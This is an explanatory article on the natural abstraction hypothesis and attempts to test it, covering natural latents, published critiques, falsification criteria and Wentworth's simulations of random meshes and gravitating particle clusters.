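# Empirical tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis

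## The hypothesis and the original plan for testing it

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the physical world has compact high-level summaries, that human concepts match those summaries, and that a wide variety of learners come to use them. A learner here is any system that forms a model from data, such as a neural network, an animal or a person. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people actually want), proposed the hypothesis as an empirical claim. In April 2021 he published a plan to test it, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

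The standard example is a gas in a sealed box. A complete description of a litre of air would list the position and velocity of every molecule, more than 10²³ numbers in all. Almost none of them help predict the state of the gas an hour later. The molecules collide chaotically, so any small uncertainty about their positions grows until the observer knows nothing about their arrangement, while the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same. For a fixed amount of gas, temperature rises and falls with the energy, so it can replace a vast amount of molecular detail. Similarly, a gear's atoms vibrate in many ways, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only one number, the angle through which the gear has turned.

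Wentworth split the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, what matters about the system far away from it fits in a summary much smaller than the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" refers to distance in time as well as in space. Information in one part of a system that helps predict parts far from it is called "information at a distance", and abstractability is the claim that there is very little of it.

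Human-compatibility has to cover much more than textbook physics. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, Wentworth's example was the water bottle beside him. About six numbers give its position and orientation, although it contains something like 6 × 10²³ particles. (The host, Daniel Filan, objected that one also needs to know whether the lid is open, and Wentworth allowed a few more numbers.) Wentworth also argued informally from how children learn words. A baby works out what "apple" means from one or two examples. Yet there are so many ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and non-apples that a learner with no prior leanings would need about 2 to the power of eight million labelled examples to single out the right one. So the baby must already have a short list of candidate concepts, roughly the same one its parents have. This is a good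 argument that people share concepts, but a much weaker one that minds in general do, since babies and parents also share a brain design.

The hypothesis matters for AI alignment because human wishes are about trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever about the states of quantum fields. If AI systems form these human concepts unprompted, then much of the work of alignment is finding the concepts inside a system and directing the system towards them. If they don't, researchers may have to focus on making AI systems use human concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, a long critical review of Wentworth's work, agree that the difficulty of alignment depends heavily on whether AI systems form these concepts unprompted.

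### Mediation, redundancy and natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborators have since defined the idea of a natural summary exactly, using a few notions from probability theory. A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain or predict what people do observe, such as the bias of a loaded die. For someone who does not know the bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, because it is evidence that the die is biased towards sixes. Once they know the bias exactly, the earlier rolls no longer help them predict the next one, and the rolls are said to be conditionally independent given the bias.

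Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X with possible values x,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair eight-sided die has 3, and a foregone conclusion has 0. The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after one learns Y. The mutual information between X and Y is the reduction,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

that is, the number of bits that each of the two variables reveals about the other. I(X;Y|Z) is the same quantity for an observer who already knows Z.

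Suppose a system has observed parts X₁, …, Xₙ, and let Λ be a candidate latent variable. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) defines Λ as a natural latent if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation requires the parts to be independent of one another given Λ, which for two parts means I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0. Redundancy requires each part alone to determine Λ, so H(Λ|Xᵢ) = 0 for every i. Real candidates nearly always satisfy these conditions only approximately, and their mediation and redundancy errors are the number of bits by which they miss each one.

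Their main example is again a gas, this time two chunks some distance apart in the same container at equilibrium. Both chunks have the same temperature, which can be found by carefully measuring either one, so the temperature satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the molecular details of one chunk don't help predict those of the other, so it also satisfies mediation.

In a simplified example, the temperature takes one of four equally likely values, which makes 2 bits, and each chunk has a further 1,000 bits of molecular detail unrelated to the other chunk. Each chunk then has an entropy of 1,002 bits, and the two share exactly 2. Temperature has no mediation error and no redundancy error. A cruder label, "warm or cold", lumps the four temperatures into two pairs. Either chunk determines this label, but the chunks still share 1 bit of information once the label is known, so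 it has a mediation error of 1 bit. The entire state of the first chunk has no mediation error, since it leaves nothing about that chunk unknown, but it has a redundancy error because the second chunk leaves 1,000 bits of it undetermined. The mediation condition therefore excludes summaries that omit shared information, while redundancy excludes those that include detail found in only one chunk. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, a plain-language essay, describes what meets both conditions as "all and only" the information that the parts share.

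A natural latent is defined over particular parts, and some choices of parts have none. The same essay gives the example of three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The bias mediates between the flips, but it cannot be determined from a single flip, and no other variable does better. If a thousand flips are divided into two batches of 500, each batch yields a decent estimate of the bias, which becomes an approximate natural latent. Similarly, the chunks of gas must be well apart because neighbouring molecules push on one another in ways that the temperature does not capture. The choice of parts also affects which variables are natural latents. When two pistons filled with different gases press against each other, they come to share a pressure, but not necessarily a temperature or a density.

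A theorem connects these definitions with convergence. Wentworth and Lorell proved that any variable that mediates between the parts determines any variable that is redundant across them. Intuitively, if X₁ and X₂ each suffice to fix a quantity, they share that information, and everything they share has to pass through the mediator. Suppose two learners make the same predictions about the same two parts, and each uses a latent variable that mediates between them. If the first learner's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of whatever variable the second learner uses. In the cartoon gas, a second learner who memorised the whole state of the first chunk could still work out the temperature from it. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because the second learner could use X₁ alone or X₂ alone as its latent variable, and the guarantee holds only if the first learner's variable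 can be recovered from either.

### The plan of April 2021

Wentworth explained in his plan why he went looking for this mathematics, most of which did not exist yet. He regarded abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims. Convergence seemed to him a more mathematical claim that theorems would eventually settle, although experiments would probably have to show which theorems were worth proving.

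He matched an experiment to each sub-claim. The test of abstractability is to run a reasonably detailed low-level simulation of something realistic, compute the information at a distance, and check whether it is low-dimensional, meaning that a few numbers capture it. The test of human-compatibility is to run the same sort of simulation and check whether the information at a distance corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Both experiments examine the simulated world directly, without a learner. The test of convergence is to train a predictor or an agent in a simulated world whose high-level variables are known in advance, then search inside the trained system for a model built out of those variables.

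The obstacle was computation, because calculating information at a distance by brute force means averaging over everything that might happen in between. Even writing down the result is impractical. For a hundred small patches of wood in a chair, each with ten possible states, a complete table of the joint distribution has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. So the first item on Wentworth's list was a practical algorithm for extracting abstractions from a simulation, which would not be fully general or very precise but would work well enough for a fair range of realistic systems. The next was an efficient way to check whether a given learner had picked up a given abstraction.

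With both available, researchers would work in a loop. They would train various learners in various environments and see which abstractions each one learned. They would then build a theory that fitted the findings, prove theorems where they could, and aim the next experiments at cases the theorems did not cover. Wentworth wanted theorems about which learners will learn which abstractions in which environments, but he said he was not yet sure what those theorems should be.

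The end product would be an instrument, "a thermometer for abstractions", that finds the abstractions in an environment and presents them in a standard form. The final test of the hypothesis would be to point the instrument at the real world and see whether it found recognisable human concepts. Thermometers are useful because, in nature, one number for each body is enough to predict which of two bodies will warm up when they touch. The plan takes for granted that there is a comparable regularity for an instrument for abstractions to measure, but whether one exists is what the hypothesis's supporters and critics dispute.

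Wentworth did not specify how small a summary must be to count as "much" smaller than its system, or which learners belong to the "wide variety". One reader who reviewed the post complained that it did not explain what would count as a success or a failure. Wentworth expected to spend at least six months on the project. Almost two years later, Chan, Lang and Jenner observed that no major empirical test had been done. Most of the effort had gone into theory meant to make the calculations tractable.

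### Two hypotheses under one name

Chan, Lang and Jenner also argued that people were conflating two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that those abstractions are well described mathematically as functions of information that is encoded many times over in the world or conserved as it travels. For example, a gear's rotation speed is redundant because it can be estimated from any small patch of the gear, whereas the velocity of a single atom is encoded only in that atom.

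Convergence, human-compatibility and discreteness fall under universality. Discreteness is the further claim that natural abstractions are separate from one another and do not form a continuum of slight variations. Abstractability in Wentworth's strict sense, that a small summary of a system captures the information relevant far away from it, belongs with redundant information. Chan, Lang and Jenner treat the looser idea, that the world permits good simplifications of some kind, as background that hardly anyone would contest.

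Universality could hold even if the mathematics is wrong. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post of May 2026, makes this point by comparing learners to animals. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to move fast through water, but the shape also depends on having a backbone, and squid hunt in the same sea with quite different bodies. Learners may likewise agree because they have similar designs, training and data, in which case their agreement reflects the learners as much as the world. One commenter replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use little time and memory, are close to universal. That would be a good reply if the learners being compared had only those pressures in common, but neural networks usually share far more.

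Information can also be redundantly encoded without matching any concept people use. A gear's rotation rate and temperature are both redundantly encoded, and so is any weighted sum of the two, but nobody thinks in terms of the sum. The mathematics alone gives no reason why a learner should not. It also doesn't determine how a learner stores what it knows. Measured by mutual information, an encrypted copy of a message is as good as the original, even if no feasible computation could decrypt it, so two learners might hold the same information in forms that neither could translate. Wentworth acknowledged something close to this on AXRP, where he said that a system could behave optimally while encrypting everything on the way in and decrypting it on the way out. He expected the structure that the mathematics leaves out to come from selection for strategies that keep working when the data or the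 system's parameters change a little.

In 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner could not point to any theorem that implied a form of universality. The later theorem about natural latents does not supply one, because it assumes that the learners' predictions already agree and concerns what one learner's variable determines about another's. Wentworth and Lorell argue that there is reason to expect more, since a predictor with limited bandwidth will tend to keep the smallest summary sufficient for its predictions, but they present this as an intuition. Evidence about redundant information, such as a simulation in which distant parts share only a few numbers, is therefore separate from evidence about universality, such as two networks with matching concepts. To connect the two, an experimenter would have to work out the natural latents of some world independently and then find them, in readable form, inside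 the learners trained on it.

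## Which results would count against the hypothesis

Wentworth does not say which learners belong to the "wide variety". This matters when two learners turn out to have different concepts, because some other difference between them could nearly always explain the mismatch. *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), an essay on the forum LessWrong, discusses when such a mismatch would refute the hypothesis and describes four differences that would each let a defender keep the hypothesis despite the mismatch.

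Two learners may form different concepts because they have different senses. If one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white camera, only the first is likely to form a concept of blue, but this wouldn't show that colour is an unnatural concept. Learners may also live in different environments. The people of North Sentinel Island, who avoid outsiders, have no concept of a laptop because they have never come across one. Learners may work under different constraints. A tarantula's brain couldn't form a concept of Bulgaria, however much information about the country it received. Learners may also have different goals. Honeybees need to recognise the dance that signals where nectar is, and people generally don't.

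If all four excuses are valid, the hypothesis covers only learners with similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, which is not a wide variety. In the limit, it reduces to the claim that identical learners form identical concepts. According to the essay, learners that agree do so almost entirely because they resemble one another.

### The pixel game

To isolate the effect of goals, the essay describes a game on a 6-by-6 board of black and white squares. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million steps the player receives a score, and the board resets to a random pattern.

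Suppose player A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half. A program that treats each square separately needs 72 rules, one for each combination of 36 positions and two colours. A program with the categories "top half" and "bottom half" needs only four. Both programs play perfectly, so A has a reason to use the categories only if something penalises long programs. If A doesn't use them, a defender of the hypothesis could blame the lack of such a constraint.

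Player B has the same board, the same view of it and the same penalty for length, but gets points for white squares on the outer rim and black squares in the inner 4-by-4 block. B would presumably use the categories "rim" and "middle" and have no use for A's. This is a thought experiment, and the essay reports no trained players. The two pairs of categories are independent. Each half of the board contains 10 rim squares and 8 middle squares, so knowing which half a square is in gives 0 bits of information about whether it is on the rim.

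The board's unusual structure weakens this apparent counterexample. If each reset colours every square independently, no square helps to predict any other. There is then no information at a distance, the only natural latent is a constant, and everything to abstract comes from the scoring rules. One commenter on the essay made a similar point and suggested putting both players on the same board. A would then have to predict B's moves and, if it were a good enough learner, would also learn "rim" and "middle".

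The previous section's definitions support the commenter in a simple case. Suppose an observer finds a finished board and knows that either A or B has just completed it, with equal probability. The two target patterns differ on 18 of the 36 squares. Any one of those 18 reveals who was playing, and once the observer knows that, the other 17 add no information. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent over those squares, whatever the observer's goals are.

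The problem is that a learner has to be trying to predict the other player. Humans live alongside honeybees, yet it took years of study to decode their dance. The essay argues that if people acquire the bees' concepts only by setting out to understand bees, it is misleading to say that the two "naturally converge".

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered in the comments on *Abstractions are not Natural*. He accepted only one of the four excuses outright, agreeing that the learners have to share most of their environment. He did not accept different senses as an excuse in principle, but said that the more the senses differ, the more capable the learners must be before they converge. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but came to use both concepts as their science improved. Another commenter mentioned Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and learned to speak through touch.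 Radio is the better example, since Keller had a human brain and human teachers.

Wentworth said that learners need not have similar goals or constraints, and that a failure to converge between learners with different ones would be among the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He added that this applies only if the learners' goals and constraints, together with the environment, reward fairly general-purpose capabilities, and the learners actually acquire them. Narrower or weaker learners will use only some of the natural abstractions, and may well use different ones from each other.

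The pixel players are extremely narrow learners, so on this account their disagreement is not evidence against the hypothesis. But making them more general by training them on many scoring rules would not lead them to shared concepts. There are 2³⁶ ways to colour the board, about 69 billion, and any of them could be the target. A player who had to be ready for all of them would have no reason to single out the top half. Generality leads to shared concepts only if some variables are useful for a great many goals, as temperature is for almost anyone working with a gas. Whether most of the real world has such variables is an empirical question.

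Wentworth sides with the gas example because, he argues, a learner has to use natural abstractions to reason correctly with little computation. It can always reason at a lower level instead, which is correct but takes a lot of computation. It can also use categories that don't fit the world, but then it will make bad predictions.

This implies an exemption for learners with unlimited computing power, which have no need to converge on the concepts others use. In a discussion under his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth imagines an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. It could predict people, and even converse with them, without using a single human concept. The exemption barely weakens the hypothesis, because every real learner has to economise, but a defender could not fairly use it to excuse an ordinary neural network's failure to converge.

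### Fixing the proviso in advance

The capability proviso is a bigger worry. Wentworth wrote that full generality requires the ability to use nearly all the natural abstractions in an environment. If this is a definition of generality, no evidence could count against the hypothesis, because a learner that lacked a natural abstraction would be excluded as not general enough. To test the statement as a prediction instead, experimenters need a measure of capability that they can apply without examining the learner's concepts.

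Experimenters could set a pass mark on a range of unfamiliar tasks and include every learner that reaches it, before examining any learner's internals. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem has a stricter condition. It requires the learners to make identical predictions, but only about the parts of the world under study. An experimenter can check this approximately from the learners' outputs alone.

If two learners meet this condition and their variables are both natural latents, the theorem guarantees that each variable determines the other, so no experiment could refute or support that claim. The theorem doesn't establish whether the variables inside trained learners even approximately satisfy the conditions, or whether the translation between them is simple enough to be useful, so a test of convergence has to measure both. A test that only checks whether some function, however complicated, turns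 one learner's variables into another's may just be checking the theorem.

An experimenter could also test the hypothesis without a pass mark, by plotting agreement against capability and looking at the slope. On Wentworth's account, learners with different goals should agree more as they become more capable, and learners with very different senses should catch up later. If agreement stayed flat or fell over a wide range of capability, that would count against the hypothesis. A defender could still claim that convergence begins just beyond the strongest learner tested, but would have to repeat the claim after each new experiment with the same result.

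*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a suggestion by another researcher, Alex Altair, that goals could be treated in a similarly graded way. Perhaps a small change in a learner's goal changes its concepts only slightly, and a large change in its concepts takes an exponentially different goal. Almost any concept could then result from some contrived goal, but ordinary goals would lead to much the same concepts. Testing this would require defining a distance between goals and another between sets of concepts, and the paper reports no known attempt to do so.

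The experimenter also needs to choose how to divide the system into parts before seeing what a network has learned. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of some point. The position of either particle reveals which side both are on, so this information is redundant. But one can describe the same pair equally well by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance alone does not reveal the side, so the redundancy is gone. Physicists use both descriptions, and an experimenter who could choose between them after seeing the results could report either a success or a failure.

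### Useful, unique and discrete abstractions

People who argue about the hypothesis often mean claims of different strength. The weaker claim is that useful abstractions exist. This is uncontroversial, and any network that successfully compresses its data supports it. The stronger claim is that the useful abstractions are unique, so that a capable learner with a concept close to "tree" has the same concept as everyone else. Only the stronger claim would allow people to assume that an AI system shares their concepts, and evidence that a network has learned *some* good summary does not support it.

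Chan, Lang and Jenner take Wentworth's uniqueness claim to mean that most learners use subsets of one fairly small common set of concepts. One learner may track a gear's angle and speed, and another its mass or temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. A learner that uses a concept from outside the set would therefore be a counterexample, but a learner that lacks some of the set's concepts would not.

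The claim about subsets has two weaknesses. First, it is trivially true if the set can grow to include whatever concepts the next learner has. An experimenter could check for this by adding learners one at a time and counting the distinct variables found so far. The count should level off if there is a small common set and keep rising if there isn't, though features that differ between training runs of the same network would also raise it. Second, two learners could each draw on the common set and still share no concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner therefore list a further claim, that general learners can acquire any member of the set when they need it. For example, someone who first sees snow as an adult learns what it is from very few examples. An experimenter could test this claim by counting the examples a trained learner needs to learn a concept it previously had no use for. But the honeybee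 objection applies here too, because showing that a learner can acquire a concept doesn't show that it would converge on it unprompted.

Discreteness makes the stronger claim more precise. If a gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T are measured in comparable units, the weighted sums aω + bT form a continuous family of candidate concepts. The hypothesis predicts that learners use ω and T but not the mixtures. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow for some blurring, since slightly different versions of a concept may suit different learners, but neighbouring concepts have to remain distinct. Wentworth, in his reply to *Abstractions are not Natural*, stressed that this prediction holds even for weak and narrow learners. They may use few of the natural abstractions, but the ones they use should still come from the discrete set. The capability proviso therefore protects discreteness less than it protects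 the rest of the hypothesis.

The definition of a natural latent determines what information the parts of a system share, but not how to divide that information into concepts. Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same criticism of the mathematics that existed in 2023. If the parts are small patches of a single gear, for example, rotation speed alone is not a natural latent over them, because patches known to turn at the same speed still share a temperature. The natural latent is the pair of rotation speed and temperature, (ω, T), but the pair (ω + T, ω − T) contains exactly the same information.

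Other choices of parts might settle the matter. Two meshed gears share a rotation speed, up to a fixed ratio, but need not share a temperature. Speed is therefore a natural latent across the two gears, while a mixture of speed and temperature is not, because neither gear's temperature can be inferred from the other gear. If many pairs of objects share one variable but not another in this way, learners that deal with many of them would have a reason to represent speed and temperature separately. This argument for discreteness is plausible, but it is not a proof.

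A direct test would train many learners to predict something that depends on both speed and temperature, such as wear on the gear, and vary the relative importance of the two smoothly from one learner to the next. If discreteness holds, all the learners should represent speed and temperature separately and combine them at the end. If it doesn't, each might represent only its own mixture of the two. The variation has to be smooth because, if half the tasks depended only on speed and the other half only on temperature, the choice of tasks would itself split the learners into two groups.

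Charlie Steiner challenged the idea that natural abstractions are discrete in *One problem with natural abstractions is there's too many of them* (2022). He argued that people have many ways of talking about one another, and that several of the resulting concepts are called "human values". If any of these concepts is natural, probably nearly all of them are, and they might even form a continuum. The more similar concepts there are, the more carefully someone would have to specify which one an AI system should use.

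A reply, *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions*, treats naturalness as a matter of degree. A concept is more natural the more strongly learning algorithms favour it, with each algorithm weighted by how efficiently it learns. This turns "a wide variety of learners" into a weighted average that researchers could specify before an experiment. However, it doesn't establish that natural abstractions are discrete, because the ranking from more to less natural could be smooth, as it would be on a continuum. Discreteness requires large gaps in the ranking.

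### Agreement among machines but not with people

Human-compatibility could fail even if all capable machines converged on the same concepts. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* expects something like this. Human concepts produce some prediction error, and the commenter thinks that any set of concepts with much lower error will be very different from ours. Machines would then move away from human concepts as they improved, possibly towards one another. So agreement between two networks is weak evidence of human-compatibility, and so is a match with human concepts that researchers have checked only in weaker systems.

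Wentworth's essay describes an extreme failure in which a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI system's internal terms might be too long to fit in the system, and milder cases in which it would fit but still be very long. He gives a probability of about 10–20% that the concepts of advanced AI systems will be fundamentally alien in the places that matter, a view he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

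Yudkowsky commented on the essay that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects AI and human concepts to diverge more when they concern actions, and most when their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, as with "easy to understand". Wentworth replied a year and a half later that he, too, would not expect an AI system to use that concept as people do, although it might need a version of it to predict people. Finding concepts of electrons or trees inside a network would therefore do little to show which of them is right. Human values would be a better test, because Yudkowsky counts them among the concepts that depend heavily on the mind that has them.

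The table below restates the sub-claims as predictions. Each prediction assumes that the experimenter chose the parts of the system, the measure of capability and the threshold for success before looking at the results.

| Sub-claim | What to measure | Result in favour | Result against | Uninformative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractability | How many numbers it takes to capture what one part of a realistic simulation reveals about distant parts | A few numbers suffice, even as the simulation becomes larger and more detailed | The summary has to grow roughly in step with the system | Distant parts share nothing, as on a freshly reset pixel board |
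| Human-compatibility | How long a translation is needed between human concepts and the summaries found in a system or learner | Short translations that keep working in new situations | Translations that are very long, or that break down as learners become more accurate | A match in a learner trained on human labels or text |
| Convergence | How simply one learner's variables translate into another's, when both are general, equally accurate and in the same environment but have different goals and constraints | Simple translations, and closer agreement as capability rises | Persistent disagreement among capable learners, or agreement that falls as capability rises | Disagreement between narrow learners, or agreement between learners with the same design and training data |
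| Discreteness | Which variables many learners use when their tasks call for a smooth range of mixtures | A few tight clusters with wide gaps between them | An even spread of mixtures | Clusters that mirror the tasks the experimenter chose |

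## Measuring information at a distance in simulated physical systems

Testing abstractability requires finding how many numbers it takes to capture everything that one part of a simulated system reveals about a distant part. The exact calculation is feasible only for tiny systems. If the two parts are separated by a 20-by-20 patch of particles, each with two possible states, then calculating how one part affects the probabilities in the other means summing over every arrangement of the patch, and there are 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, of those. For a single row of particles, a shortcut is to do the sum one particle at a time, but in a sheet the computation this takes grows exponentially with the width.

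Computer scientists call problems like this #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"). Solving a #P problem means counting a puzzle's solutions, which is at least as hard as deciding whether it has any, as in the better-known NP problems. #P-hardness describes the worst case, and particular systems may be much easier, but Wentworth concluded that he would need approximations from the start. Storing the answer is also difficult, because a full table grows exponentially with the number of parts, as with the patches of wood in the chair.

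### A random linear world

Wentworth started with a kind of system that makes the calculation easy. In *Computing Natural Abstractions*, which he also published in April 2021, he joined 50,000 points on a plane into a mesh of triangles and put a variable at each point. Each variable is a randomly weighted sum of some of its neighbours, plus noise from a normal distribution. He suggested picturing a solid object whose molecules push on one another elastically while heat jostles them.

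In a world like this, a covariance matrix contains everything that one neighbourhood of variables, X, reveals about another, Y. It has a row for each variable in X, a column for each variable in Y, and an entry for how strongly the two vary together. Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

Cov(X,Y) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece links one pattern of variation in X, given by the weights u, to one pattern in Y, given by the weights v. The singular value σ is the strength of the link. The rank of the matrix is the number of non-zero singular values. If the rank is three, three numbers computed from X contain all the information X has about Y, however many variables make up X.

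Wentworth picked two distant neighbourhoods of 109 and 129 variables. The three largest singular values of their covariance matrix were about 600,000, 122 and 0.19, and the eighth was 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Rounding errors make true zeros show up as tiny numbers, so he judged that at most seven of the values were non-zero, and probably about three. When he paired the first neighbourhood with a different distant one, he found at most eight, and again probably three.

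He then checked whether the summary of the first neighbourhood was the same for both distant neighbourhoods. The two leading sets of weights had correlations of about 0.996, and the next few were also similar. So roughly the same summary is useful at different distant locations, as the hypothesis predicts. Other runs gave summaries of two, four or five numbers. The method failed mainly when the randomly chosen neighbourhoods overlapped or lay very close together.

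These counts are based on covariance, which is not the same as information. For normally distributed variables, the shared information in bits is

I(X;Y) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²),

where the ρᵢ are the correlations between matched pairs of weighted sums. Two quantities that barely vary can be almost perfectly correlated and still have a tiny covariance. In the first test, the third singular value is about three million times smaller than the largest, but that alone doesn't show that the third component carries little information. Repeating the count with correlations would have been a better test, and Wentworth did not report doing so.

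The variables along a neighbourhood's boundary always provide an easy summary of it, because they screen off its interior from the rest of the mesh. To check that his summary wasn't just these boundary variables, Wentworth enlarged a neighbourhood step by step around a fixed centre. The number of summary variables stayed flat as the number of boundary variables grew.

Wentworth also replaced the mesh with a random graph, in which any variable can connect to any other. He expected the result to break down because even the most distant variables in such a graph are only a few steps apart. The summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers, still far fewer than the neighbourhoods contained, but they were no longer reliably the same for different distant neighbourhoods. When a commenter asked whether the planar result would hold in more dimensions, Wentworth pointed to these graphs, which fit naturally only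 into spaces with many dimensions.

Wentworth chose a variance of 2/3 for the weights because it lies on the border between two regimes in which the summary is small for trivial reasons. If the weights are much smaller, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and if they are much larger, a single component dominates everything else. He argued that if the world abstracts well at this border, it should abstract well everywhere.

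### Why the rank comes out low

Information crosses the mesh one layer of variables at a time, and each layer multiplies it by a matrix of random weights. A few directions nearly always come to dominate a long product of matrices. Suppose a signal has two equal components, and each step multiplies one by 0.9 and the other by 0.5. After 20 steps, 12% of the first component is left but only 0.0001% of the second. Products of random matrices similarly stretch or shrink different directions at different exponential rates, so the gap between the leading direction and the rest widens with distance. The number of steps this takes depends on the width of the layers, so the argument predicts a low rank at a sufficient distance, but it doesn't predict Wentworth's figure of three.

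The same mechanism operates in more realistic models. Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, studied physical systems with short-range interactions on a long cylinder. In such a system, a transfer matrix relates each slice of the cylinder to the next. Applying the matrix L times, to link two regions L slices apart, multiplies the strength of each pattern by (λᵢ/λ₀)ᴸ, where λᵢ is the pattern's eigenvalue and λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue. Gordon and colleagues proved that when the gap is long compared with the cylinder's circumference, the best highly compressed summary of one region depends only on the pattern that fades most slowly.

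A low rank therefore requires little more than local interactions and enough distance. This is encouraging for abstractability because real physics is also local, but it makes the simulation a weak test, since a large random mesh was unlikely to give any other result. Wentworth said he had strongly expected it to work months before he ran it.

Abstractability is more at risk in systems that don't behave like random meshes. An optical fibre carries billions of bits across an ocean because engineers designed it to keep the signal from fading. Living things also copy large amounts of information over long distances. In the comments on his original plan, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis Project Intro*, Wentworth gave the example of the DNA that similar trees share. One tree's sequence helps to predict another's, so it belongs in the summary of a tree, but it is far too long for anyone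 to remember. He argued that people can still have a concept of the sequence, and reason about it, without knowing its contents. That may preserve human-compatibility, but a genome is still a large summary. It is much smaller than a list of the tree's atoms, however.

Commenters on *Computing Natural Abstractions* raised a related worry about optimised systems, where many parts adjust together to keep some quantity under control. Wentworth replied that an optimiser will make information about that quantity available wherever it needs it, which should make the quantity a natural abstraction. He said he had not yet worked out the mathematics. Simulations of the random mesh can't resolve the question, because the mesh contains nothing like a genome or a thermostat.

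### Two clusters of particles

Wentworth (2023), in *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system*, applied the same decomposition to gravity. He placed one cluster of particles at random in a cube with sides of length 1, and a second cluster in an identical cube shifted by two units along each axis. The gravitational potential that the first cluster creates at particle j of the second is

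φ(yⱼ, x) = −Σᵢ 1/|yⱼ − xᵢ|,

where yⱼ is the position of particle j and x lists the positions of all the particles in the first cluster. The text of the post gives about 1,000 particles per cluster, but the code printed below it sets 500 for the first and 450 for the second. Going by the code, the test asks whether 450 potentials depend on 1,500 coordinates through a much shorter list of numbers.

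The test uses the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives that records how much each potential changes when each coordinate changes slightly. If the coordinates affect the potentials only through a summary h(x) of k numbers, the chain rule splits the Jacobian into two factors:

∂φ/∂x = (∂φ/∂h)(∂h/∂x).

A product of this form has rank at most k, because everything passes through k numbers. Counting the non-zero singular values of the Jacobian therefore shows how small a summary could be, at least for arrangements close to the one tested.

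Three numbers should be enough to summarise the first of two very distant clusters, because it acts like a single mass at its centre of mass. If the clusters overlap, there may be no short summary, since each particle interacts strongly with its neighbours. Wentworth tested distances in between and found that the singular values fell in steps. A handful of components gave a relative precision of about 14%, and adding a few more barely helped until there were enough to reach the next step down. After about 120 components, the values were down to the level of numerical error.

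The staircase probably comes from the way a cluster's gravity can be described by a series of multipole moments. The first is the cluster's total mass. The next three numbers give its centre of mass, five more describe how stretched or flattened it is, seven describe finer irregularities, and so on. Each group matters less than the one before, by a factor that depends on the distance between the clusters. Total mass doesn't appear in the Jacobian because it stays the same when particles move. The running total of the other numbers goes 3, 8, 15, 24 and reaches 120 with the tenth of these groups. The agreement with Wentworth's rough figure may be partly luck, because the point at which rounding errors take over depends on the computer's precision.

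Programmers already use this series in the fast multipole method, which speeds up gravity calculations by summarising distant clusters. Wentworth acknowledged that this partly answered his question in advance, and saw his test as a check on how close the method comes to the smallest possible summary. The series also implies, though he did not test this, that the size of the summary needed for a given precision depends on the clusters' size and separation and hardly at all on the number of particles, as abstractability requires. A cluster of five million particles would need about as many numbers as a cluster of 500.

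The staircase also shows why a single figure for the size of a summary can mislead. With perfect arithmetic, the singular values would never reach zero, and the summary could grow until it had as many numbers as there were potentials to predict. A commenter on the April 2021 plan had anticipated this, arguing that researchers should ask how much information at a distance each extra dimension adds. The commenter expected diminishing returns that never quite reach zero. For example, someone who already knows the temperature and pressure of a box of gas can predict slightly better by also checking for air currents.

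Wentworth said that the Jacobian method fails in discrete systems, which have no derivatives, and in chaotic systems, where derivatives typically grow without limit. He thought chaos was probably responsible for much of the abstractability of the real world.

### The obstacle of chaos

Wentworth's first approach had already failed in 2021 because of chaos. After the linear experiment, he had planned to treat more complicated systems as approximately linear within small regions and use the results to build a theory. He reported the failure in the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

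Wentworth proposed that natural abstractions are the information that survives chaos, as the energy of a gas does when the positions of its molecules become unpredictable. The LessWrong post *Maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* argues that most other information should disappear. If ten digits in a long string of zeros and ones are unknown, there are 1,024 ways to fill them in. A random function that turns the string into a single zero or one will give zero for about half of these and one for the rest, so knowing all the other digits barely helps predict the output. If predicting a gas far into the future resembles computing such a function, a few unknown details will wipe out nearly all information about its future state, except for conserved quantities.

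A method for finding which information survives has to detect which information chaos destroys. Wentworth had hoped to do this locally, by measuring how fast nearby trajectories separate in a small region, but he realised that this can't work. The trajectories of a chaotic system keep coming back arbitrarily close to where they started, without ever exactly repeating. Between returns they loop through the rest of the system's possible states, so an observer who sees only a small region can't tell whether they will come back.

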